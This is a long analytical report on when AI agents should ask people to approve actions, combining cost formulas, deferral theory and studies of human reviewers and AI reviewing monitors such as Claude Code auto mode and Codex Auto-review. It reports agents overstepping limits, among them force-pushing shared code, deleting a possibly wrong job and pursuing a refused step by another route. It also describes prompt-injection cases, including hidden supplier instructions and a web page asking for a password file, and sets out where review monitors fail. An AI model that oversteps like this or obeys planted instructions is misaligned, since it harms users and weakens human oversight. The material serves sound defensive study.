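The expected loss is $1,000 a day from the risky actions and $20 from the minor ones. A reviewer who sees only the risky actions and stops 17% of the harmful ones prevents $170 of expected loss a day. If the same reviewer sees all 210 actions and *d* falls to 5%, the reviews prevent only $51. At $2 per review, reviewing every action would cost the company $400 more a day and prevent $119 less in expected losses.

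The basic rule would have excluded the minor actions anyway, since even a perfect reviewer would save only 10 cents on each. Fatigue matters more for borderline cases. Here the 200 extra requests reduced the losses that reviewers prevented on risky actions by $120, or 60 cents per request if each contributed equally. This raises the cost of a request from $2 to $2.60. An action whose review would prevent $2.30 of loss passes the basic rule, but the company is better off not sending it for review.

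*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accounts for fatigue when deciding whether an AI or a person should classify an image. It bases each decision on the image and on how many cases the person has already handled. In one set of tests, with 200 images per session, the simulated person's accuracy rose over the first 5 to 20 cases and later declined towards a floor of 40–50%. The system was more accurate than earlier methods at every division of work between the AI and the person that the paper tested. However, all the fatigue was simulated, and the simulated people never recovered within a session. A company would have to measure how quickly its own reviewers tire and whether breaks help.

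An agent can also ask fewer questions by looking for the answer first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a busy person. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of failed searches, which depends on the penalty assigned to a question. In the paper's example, the agent should ask at once if the penalty is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. The customer-service agent should similarly check the delivery record before asking an employee whether a lamp has arrived. Searching first only works for missing facts. An agent that an impostor has deceived can search for longer and still propose the wrong payout change.

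There may also be a limit to how much an organisation should spend on reviews in total. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, borrow a result from the economics of computer security. Under certain assumptions about how spending reduces risk, an organisation should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss on preventing it. In the illustration, that limit would be about $375 a day, so spending $420 to review everything would be too much even if reviewers never tired.

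### Chow's reject option and learning to defer

The basic rule comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave such a machine the option of rejecting a character instead of naming it. He assigned a loss to each kind of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, and looked for the design with the lowest expected loss. His 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the best rejection rule and a general relation between error and rejection rates.

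Under the modern form of Chow's rule, a machine should decline to answer whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the penalty for declining. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states this as a theorem. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers. If the penalty is 0.2 for declining and 1 for a wrong answer, the machine should answer only when one of the two is more than 80% likely.

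Setting *d* = 1 in the formula for *p*\* gives *c*/*L*, which is Chow's rule. In his model, rejection has a fixed cost regardless of who handles the rejected cases or how well. That assumption is reasonable if a clerk can read nearly every character the machine can't, but poor if a reviewer misses most fraud.

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed cost with the person's own expected error on each case, an approach they called learning to defer. They proved that rejection with a fixed cost is the special case in which the person's loss is the same every time. In their example, a model is unsure about a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma, but it should still decide those cases itself if the doctor is even worse at spotting this form. In experiments with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent, deferring in this way improved accuracy,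 fairness or both.

For the customer-service company, this means that *d* depends on both the reviewer and the action. Someone on the payments team may be good at spotting a forged bank letter but poor at judging a photograph of a broken lamp. The reviewer may also have information the agent lacks, such as fraud reports outside its scope, which is a good reason to ask even when the agent seems certain.

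The company can't estimate a separate value for every possible call, so it has to group them. Huang and Zhou describe the trade-off in sorting actions by reversibility and impact. If the groups are too coarse, the rules block safe actions, and if they are too fine, the classification becomes a burden to maintain.

### Rules based on confidence, irreversibility and spending

Several published rules list triggers, any one of which is enough to involve a person, so nobody has to estimate *p* and *d*. Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one such rule as a formula with three conditions. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents and people, has a similar rule. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a test of when agents stop for approval, includes a longer list of triggers in the models' instructions.

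| Rule | Confidence | Irreversibility | Cost or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roitman | Chance of success below a threshold | Any action on a list of irreversible ones | Cost above the agent's spending limit |
| *A2H* | Confidence in the next action below a threshold | Actions flagged in advance, such as deleting a database or transferring funds | The agent is looping or has exceeded its step limit |
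| *SteerBench-Work* | Low confidence, or conflicting or suspect evidence | Destructive actions, or ones that are hard to reverse outside the workspace | Costly actions |

These rules are easy to enforce, but they can give different results from the cost formula. Applied literally, Roitman's rule would hold every delivery email for approval, and so would IMDA's trigger for irreversible actions. Under the cost formula, if a wrong update costs €5 to fix, a €2 review by a good reviewer is worthwhile only if more than 44% of updates are wrong.

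A payout change has the opposite problem. The change costs nothing, an employee can undo it until the next payment, and a deceived agent may be highly confident. None of Roitman's three conditions would apply unless the company had listed payout changes as irreversible. Under the instructions in *SteerBench-Work*, the agent would ask a person, because they also cover sensitive actions. They explicitly tell the model not to ask merely because it is about to commit to something. If an action is internal, reversible, free and well supported by evidence, the agent should continue.

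Roitman adjusts the confidence threshold for the stakes. He suggests that a medical agent escalate when its chance of success falls below 90%, but that 50% may be enough for an agent that summarises content. Even under the stricter threshold, an agent can act without asking when it has a 10% chance of failure. Not every failure causes harm, but if every failure were a fraudulent payout change, 10% would be 450 times the threshold calculated for the good reviewer.

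A sensible compromise is to use the cost formula to write a list of triggers and have the gateway enforce it. The list would include payout changes but not routine delivery emails, and the formula would also give a figure for the spending limit.

### Uncertain probabilities and unreliable confidence

A company rarely knows *p*. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exact, which in practice they never are. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the probabilities make a single threshold suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Per-class thresholds worked better than Chow's rule on images from several remote-sensing instruments. This is another reason to set thresholds by type of action.

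The company doesn't need an exact figure because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* notes, all that matters is which side of the threshold the probability falls on. If the company is fairly sure that between 0.05% and 0.25% of payout changes are fraudulent, asking the good reviewer is the cheapest choice across the whole range. Logs can narrow the range.

A harder problem is that the rule itself can change *p*. If refunds under €220 don't need approval, fraudsters who discover this will ask for €210. An estimate of *p* based on last year's customers then no longer applies, which is another reason to cap total refunds.

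It is tempting to treat a model's 99% confidence as a 1% chance of harm, but confidence is little help against deception. Roitman recommends combining several signals:

- the score that a separate checker gives the agent's work
- the number of the agent's assumptions that later evidence has contradicted
- the share of its budget that the agent has used
- how unfamiliar the situation is.

In his sample code, two contradicted assumptions trigger immediate escalation. That could help against an impostor. If someone claims to have lost access to their old email address, but the company's records show the customer logging in with it that morning, the contradiction is better evidence than the agent's confidence score.

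### Catastrophic and repeated losses

Expected loss is a poor guide to losses that a company couldn't survive. Suppose an action has a one in five million chance of causing a $5 million loss that would bankrupt the company. The expected loss is $1, so a $2 review costs more than it saves on average, even if the reviewer is perfect, but most owners would still want someone to check.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that rely on stored information, adds a second test. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is low enough and the probability of a large loss is below a separate cap. A cap of one in ten million would block the action above, but nobody can reliably distinguish one in five million from one in ten million. For this kind of action, removing the operation from the agent's scope is safer, and would have saved PocketOS's database.

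The formula also treats the risk of each action as independent, but an agent's mistakes often share a cause. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A supplier's web page contains a hidden instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent then places 40 orders with the remaining supplier at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. It overpays by at most about 8,300 rupees per order, but the total could exceed 330,000 rupees.

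They propose a formula that includes this effect. If *a* is the share of actions that run without review and *h* is the expected harm from one of them, the cost per action is

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *h·a*(1 + *βa*),

where *β* measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If *β* is zero, the company should review everything or nothing, depending on whether *h* is larger than *c*. If *β* is 1.5 and *h* is 0.3 times the cost of a review, the best choice is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. At 0.8 times, that falls to 8%.

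The formula explains why a company might review a sample of low-stakes actions even when each review costs more than it is likely to save on that action, because one review may expose a mistake that the agent is about to repeat. But the formula assumes that reviewers catch every mistake. Darapaneni and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has measured *h* or *β* for a working agent. Reviewers can repeat mistakes too. If a forged bank letter fools the payments team once, *d* may be close to zero for every later request that uses the same forgery.

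A calculation for one action also misses what several agents can do together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can't read sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. The loss from that approval depends on everything the other agent can do, so the company has to account for the other agent's abilities in *L*.

### What a cost figure leaves out

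*L* is easy to underestimate because some of the loss falls on other people. If a thief receives a customer's payment and the company doesn't compensate the customer, the company may lose only the cost of a few support calls. A threshold based on that figure would let through changes that are disastrous for the customer, so *L* should include the customer's loss whether or not the company reimburses it.

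Some decisions need a person even if review costs more than it saves. Darapaneni and colleagues treat these as legal constraints, outside the calculation. For example, they set the share of unreviewed actions to zero for decisions with legal effect on an individual under Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The company then calculates thresholds only for the other decisions. A similar duty can exist without a statute. A customer whom the company wrongly accuses of fraud may reasonably expect a named employee to have made that decision and to be able to explain it.

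Someone also has to be accountable for the threshold. Parisel advises that the policy owner choose the value, using calculations as evidence, and record the reasons and the data behind them. His threshold is for identifying high-impact connections between agents, but the advice applies here too. For payout changes, the record should state where the $10,000 came from and who estimated the reviewer's detection rate.

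## What human reviewers catch and miss

The weak reviewer's detection rate of 0.136 in the payout example comes from a study of 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code used to ask for approval of each action unless the user chose otherwise. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have sent actions to a reviewing model by default. Anthropic published the study a week before the change to justify it.

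### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

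The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. The remaining cells of this table follow by subtraction:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
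| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person check every command as well as the model would have added little in this study. It would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the model blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which is where a company would most need human review. The study can't show how well people do when they see only the few actions that a model escalates, because no tester worked that way.

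Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the model's refusal rate stayed flat. For the payout change, where a review costs $2 and a fraudulent change loses $10,000, review is worthwhile at a 17% refusal rate if more than one change in 850 is fraudulent, and at 5% if more than one in 250 is.

Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but differences between testers may also contribute. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't state whether it assigned the timing at random. If it didn't, careless testers may be overrepresented in the late group, because people who click through requests quickly reach the fiftieth sooner.

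### How far to trust the result

Anthropic reported the study in a product announcement, and it sells the automatic alternative, so it gains if customers let agents run longer without stopping. But the basic design is good because the testers didn't know what the study measured, and the model judged the same commands they did. With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way.

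The larger doubt is whether the testers resemble people at work, since they had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose company depends on a database has more reason to read a command that deletes it, and is more likely to recognise the database's name. But the testers knew they were under evaluation, which probably made them more careful, and most real sessions contain no dangerous command. An employee who knows the system may well do better than 13.6%, but a company shouldn't assume 90% without measuring it. The study also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so it gives a value for *d* but not for *f*.

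Anthropic's usage data supports the same conclusion, though less reliably. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the reviewing model. However, users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

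Willison (2026), in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the model still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic itself advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice is compatible with its study only if such reviews are rare and deliberate, because a person is likely to approve a production change that arrives as the sixtieth request of the afternoon.

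### An old problem with automatic systems

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this weakness to what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator loses skill and awareness of the situation, and is then least prepared to step in when it matters. Later research described *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and *complacency*, in which people monitor a reliable system less closely.

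These effects are different from approval fatigue. In Anthropic's figures, fatigue could explain why the share of dangerous commands that testers rejected fell from 17% to 5%, but not why they approved about 83% of them early in their sessions. A company that only cuts the number of requests may keep its reviewers at the 17% level, which is still poor.

People also seem to be bad judges of their own reviewing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants six programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. Participants failed to fix it in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor sign of whether they have checked the code.

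### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that many of them click through by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the requests are probably harmless. The approval rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%.

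An approval rate can set an upper limit on the detection rate, provided the company knows how common harmful requests are. If reviewers approve a share *A* of all requests, and a share *p* is harmful, then even if every refusal was correct,

*d* ≤ (1 − *A*)/*p*.

When *A* is 97%, reviewers reject only 3% of requests. If one request in ten is harmful, they can stop at most 30% of the harmful ones. If only one in 100 is harmful, they could be stopping all of them. Likewise, the 600 approved refunds in the customer-service example don't show whether reviewers miss bad refunds until an audit finds one among them.

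Users may repeatedly approve an agent's requests without trusting it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that they may do so out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If a company treats approvals as support for a higher threshold, it could loosen its rules because its staff are overworked. Many users have also written permanent rules that let some commands through without a request, so the 97% covers only the requests that still reach them.

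The same Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which is strong evidence that they don't accept whatever appears on the screen. But most rejected plans were probably not dangerous. In about 400,000 sessions that Anthropic analysed for *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and only 20% of those about how to do it. A user who wants the login page built differently will reject a safe plan, and then approve the individual commands because the details don't interest them.

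Plans may still be a better place for human judgement because people already read them. Testing whether they would also notice a harmful step would require planting harmful plans, as Anthropic did with commands. Anthropic's 39% figure comes from ordinary use, so it can't be compared with the 13.6% as a detection rate.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic found in its February study of agent autonomy that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt more often. Anthropic argues that these users are still watching, and that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. It therefore advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because it expects such a requirement to add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

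The pattern fits that account, but it has other explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have changed a setting they disliked as soon as they found it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. None of this measures how many harmful actions users caught while watching, because nobody planted harmful actions to test them.

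Watching an agent work also suits programming better than most work. Anthropic notes that a developer can test the agent's code before releasing it. No equivalent test shows whether the person asking for a new payout account is the customer. The company can let employees watch the agent draft replies and interrupt when the tone is wrong, but it should hold a payout change until someone has checked it.

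### What the request shows

Many approval requests give the reviewer little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups. One request read "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains, so a reviewer could read it carefully and still not know what they were approving.

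*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much it helps to improve approval requests. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the tool is allowed, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

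Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests rejected | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
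| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

In the auditor example, the last display showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor, with links to the logged events behind this. The reviewer still had to decide whether sending it was allowed.

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first display to the last, and 22.5 of those points came from adding information. The consequence display's advantage over the plain log is less certain: after adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Reviews were also about five seconds faster at the median with the consequence display than with the log. A company that can't build the consequence display would still get most of the measured benefit by showing the exact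 call, the original instruction and the history.

The volunteers also rejected more legitimate requests with the consequence display, 17 of 120 compared with 10 of 120 with the short description. Whether the consequence display is worth using depends on how common harm is. In the payout change example, with one fraud in 1,000 changes, each fraud loses $10,000 and stopping a genuine customer costs $5. If reviewers performed as the volunteers did, the consequence display would prevent about $3.08 more loss per change than the short description. Wrongly stopped changes would cost about 29 cents more per change, and each review would take 17 seconds longer. At one fraud in 100,000, the extra protection would be worth only 3 cents per change.

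The absolute rates are probably better than reviewers would achieve in real work. Half the requests were unsafe, so volunteers had good reason to be suspicious, and even those with the short description stopped 45% of them. The volunteers were also unpaid, only 20 people used each display, and the researchers didn't register their analysis in advance. In the hardest cases, where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the two fuller displays.

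Consequence statements also have to be accurate. The volunteers saw correct ones, but in a separate test the software that produces them detected only 89.2% of violations. A confident statement that omits a violation could leave a reviewer worse off than the log alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar danger in a redesigned display of an agent's steps. The redesign made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. One possible reason is that it showed green check marks even beside requirements the system had wrongly confirmed.

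For the customer-service agent, a good approval request might state that someone asked for the change from an email address first seen yesterday, and that Friday's $1,200 payment would go to the new account. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests also show whether the user could recover from the action, which in this case would be possible until Friday.

A refusal also needs a clear effect. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. If an employee refuses a payout change, the gateway should block any further attempt for that customer until someone reopens the case.

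### Reviewers who know the work

Skill in the task at hand seems to help more than experience with agents. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the order is what one would expect, since a person can't notice a missing rule in billing code without understanding the rule.

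General technical expertise helps less against a deceptive agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised, in nine settings such as screening job applicants and managing email. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong, although 75.3% had felt confident they could perceive AI's risks. Technical experts did worse than others in some settings because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content.

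These results support sending a payout change to the payments team, as the company's policy already does. A software engineer may understand the agent much better than the payments team does and still accept a forged bank letter. For the same reason, the company should be wary of a reviewer whose main qualification is long experience approving the agent's requests.

People may also know things that no system records. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, consider human participation indispensable for this reason. A user's instructions are often vague, and no model can supply a preference that the user never expressed. In April 2026, 15 of the 21 commercial agent systems they examined asked for approval while the agent ran. Their argument is good for decisions that depend on what someone wants, but weaker for commands that are dangerous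 whatever the user wants, which are the kind Anthropic's testers missed.

### Fewer requests, and better chosen

Sending reviewers fewer requests doesn't make them read more carefully from the start, though it should keep them from tiring. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. A second group reviewed only 10 actions, because a model let 8 acceptable ones run automatically. That group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, so removing harmless requests brought no improvement.

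The sessions were hardly long enough to tire anyone. People who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions. Yan's result therefore doesn't contradict the decline that Anthropic measured over 50 requests, but it does suggest that filtering alone won't make casual reviewers careful.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, rather than "allow" or "never". They later approved 66.8% of the excessive actions, compared with 40.3% among people who reviewed each action individually. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan's study wasn't designed to test that. Companies should therefore settle clear cases in the policy. For example, if nobody should ever change a payout account by email, it is safer to block those changes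 automatically than to ask someone to approve them.

Approval varied widely with the action. Among people who were asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone an airport unasked, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Most people can imagine how a burglar might use that post, but they might not see the danger if the request showed only a tool name and a string of arguments.

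When a filter decides what a reviewer sees, harmful actions can get past either one. If the filter escalates 90% of harmful actions and the reviewer stops 90% of those, together they stop 81%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of its internal agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 after further filtering. However carefully people read those 50, they can't catch a harmful record that the filter left out.

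Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. That is sensible, although nobody has shown how long a rotation should be. The company could start by limiting each employee to well under 50 requests in a sitting, then test whether the limit helps.

### Planting test cases

Real fraud is too rare to show how good a reviewer is. If one payout change in 1,000 is fraudulent, the company would need about 20,000 requests to see 20 frauds, and it would learn of the ones it missed only when customers complained. It can plant fake requests instead. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends planting prohibited or ambiguous proposals and measuring how often reviewers reject them, how long the reviews take and how heavy the reviewers' workload is.

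Even 20 planted requests can separate a good reviewer from a weak one. If the payments team refuses 18, its true detection rate is probably between 70% and 97%. If it refuses 3, the range is about 5% to 36%. Either result would be much better than a guess for use in the cost formula. The planted requests should arrive at different points in a shift, since a team that does well at 9 a.m. may not do well at 5 p.m.

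Planted cases may improve reviewing as well as measure it. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. Participants fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in those tasks and 51.4% in the next round. Practice could account for some of the gain, and their confidence did not match their results any better. Li and colleagues report that over 90% of the participants who perceived the risk felt more cautious after taking part, but they may still miss the next attack.

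Alertness can fade quickly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is based on only six people, but it suggests that an annual exercise would do little to keep reviewers alert. A few planted requests every week would be better, as long as they stay rare enough that reviewers don't start looking for tests and treating everything else as safe.

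The gateway must block planted requests even if the reviewer approves them. The company should also include genuine requests that look odd, such as one from a customer who has just moved abroad and changed banks. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything unusual, and the company would learn from its customers that genuine requests were being refused.

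## Using a second AI model to review actions

A company can test a reviewing model with planted requests too, and it can run thousands overnight instead of planting a few each week. The model responds in seconds and doesn't tire. But it also makes mistakes, and many depend on what information it receives about an action. Anthropic and OpenAI have published details of their systems, auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex.

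### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the reviewing model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes these steps:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text, run immediately. So do commands that match a narrow rule the user has written.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run, because a developer can inspect and undo them later.
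3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. The filter gives a single yes-or-no answer and has instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, the model judges it again, this time reasoning before it answers.

If the second pass also blocks the action, the agent receives a refusal and an instruction to find a safer method rather than work around the block.

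Auto mode suspends standing rules that are too broad, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python". That rule in effect allows anything, since a Python script can do whatever the user's account can. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026, and many of those rules were this broad.

Anthropic tuned the reviewing model mainly to catch agents that do more than the user wanted or misjudge what an action will affect. In one internal case, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to a colleague. A customer-service agent could make the same mistake if two customers were called Maria Silva and it refunded the wrong one.

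An agent can also delegate part of a task to a second agent. The second agent receives the assignment as though a user had written it, so everything in it looks authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the assignment before the second agent starts, then each of its actions, and finally its report.

### What the reviewing model receives

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the reviewing model to approve a bad action. For example, an agent might write that the user "implicitly approved" a deletion when the user had not.

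Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls from the reviewing model's input, because hostile instructions are most likely to appear there. If a web page contains an instruction to send a password file to a stranger, the reviewing model sees only the agent's attempt to send the file, which the user didn't ask for. Before tool results reach the agent, a separate check scans them for hostile instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.

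Anthropic withheld the agent's text and the tool results partly for security and partly because including them made the reviewing model do worse on cases in which an agent had overreached. Given only the tool calls, the model missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. It therefore needs the user's messages to judge an action, but they aren't always enough. If an agent deletes "job abc123", the reviewing model can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a database or made it up.

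According to Anthropic's current manual, the reviewing model now also receives the project's standing instructions. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code shows the model whether there is any.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a manual page for Codex, describes a different design, in which the reviewing model receives the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up itself, but rarely does. It is more likely to find out where a job number came from, but it may also read more text written by an attacker or the agent.

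Neither design suits customer service without changes, because both treat the user's messages as evidence of permission. In customer service, an impostor could explicitly ask for a customer's payments to be sent to a new account. The company would have to tell the reviewing model that a customer's message can show what the customer wants but can't authorise a payout change. It would also have to supply facts from its own records, such as when the customer last logged in.

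### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions. The reviewing model was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second pass | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass spares about 810 harmless actions in every 10,000, but it also lets through more of the harmful ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the costs. In the terms of the cost formula, the second pass lowers the false positive rate *f* by 8.1 percentage points and the detection rate *d* by 10.4. If harmful actions are rare, it is worthwhile when

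0.104·*p·L* < 0.081·*b*,

that is, when the expected loss from an unreviewed action is less than about 78% of the cost of wrongly stopping a harmless one. Most coding commands carry a tiny expected loss, so the second pass makes sense there. The payout change carries an expected loss of $10, and stopping a genuine customer costs $5. At these error rates the strict filter alone would cost the company about $1.08 per change, compared with $1.72 with the second pass. Those rates come from coding, though, and the company would have to measure its own.

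The 17% is also imprecise. It corresponds to 9 misses in *n* = 52 cases, a share *s* of 0.173. Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, gives the 95% interval as

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

This means the model might miss roughly 9% to 30% of overreaching actions. The 11% it missed in Anthropic's later comparison with 1,053 testers falls inside that range, though the commands were different. Anthropic drew the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude harm that nobody noticed, which a reviewing model may also find harder to catch.

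Even with a false positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks can be mistakes, because harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, 10,000 actions include ten harmful ones, of which the model stops about eight. It also blocks about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks are mistakes. This is tolerable in Claude Code because the agent usually needs just one more attempt after a wrong block, but it would be much less tolerable if each block froze a customer's account.

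### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had written for permission. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user hadn't agreed to that. In other cases, the reviewing model treated approval of one action as permission for similar actions later.

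Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the model's instructions, but every change made the results worse overall. This is plausible because people rarely spell out what they are permitting. Requiring exact permission for every step would bring back the interruptions the reviewer was meant to remove, but if the reviewer can infer permission, it will sometimes approve actions the user didn't mean to allow.

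The current rules require more precise permission for dangerous actions. Anthropic's configuration manual divides blocks into two kinds. A *soft* block doesn't apply if the action is covered by a listed exception or the user's message specifically describes it. "Clean up the repo" doesn't permit a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. A *hard* block applies whatever the user writes. Sending private data outside the organisation is hard-blocked by default, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

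Users can also add restrictions in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewing model blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the software sometimes shortens a long conversation to save space, and if it drops that message, the restriction is lost. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a guarantee. The same advice applies to companies, because a developer's personal exception can override the organisation's soft blocks. A fixed rule in the organisation's central settings takes effect before the reviewing model receives the action, and developers can't override it.

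### Reviewing only what leaves the sandbox

Most of what Codex does happens inside a sandbox, where actions run without review. When the agent needs to cross the sandbox boundary, for example to reach a blocked website or edit a file elsewhere, Auto-review has a second Codex agent decide whether to allow it.

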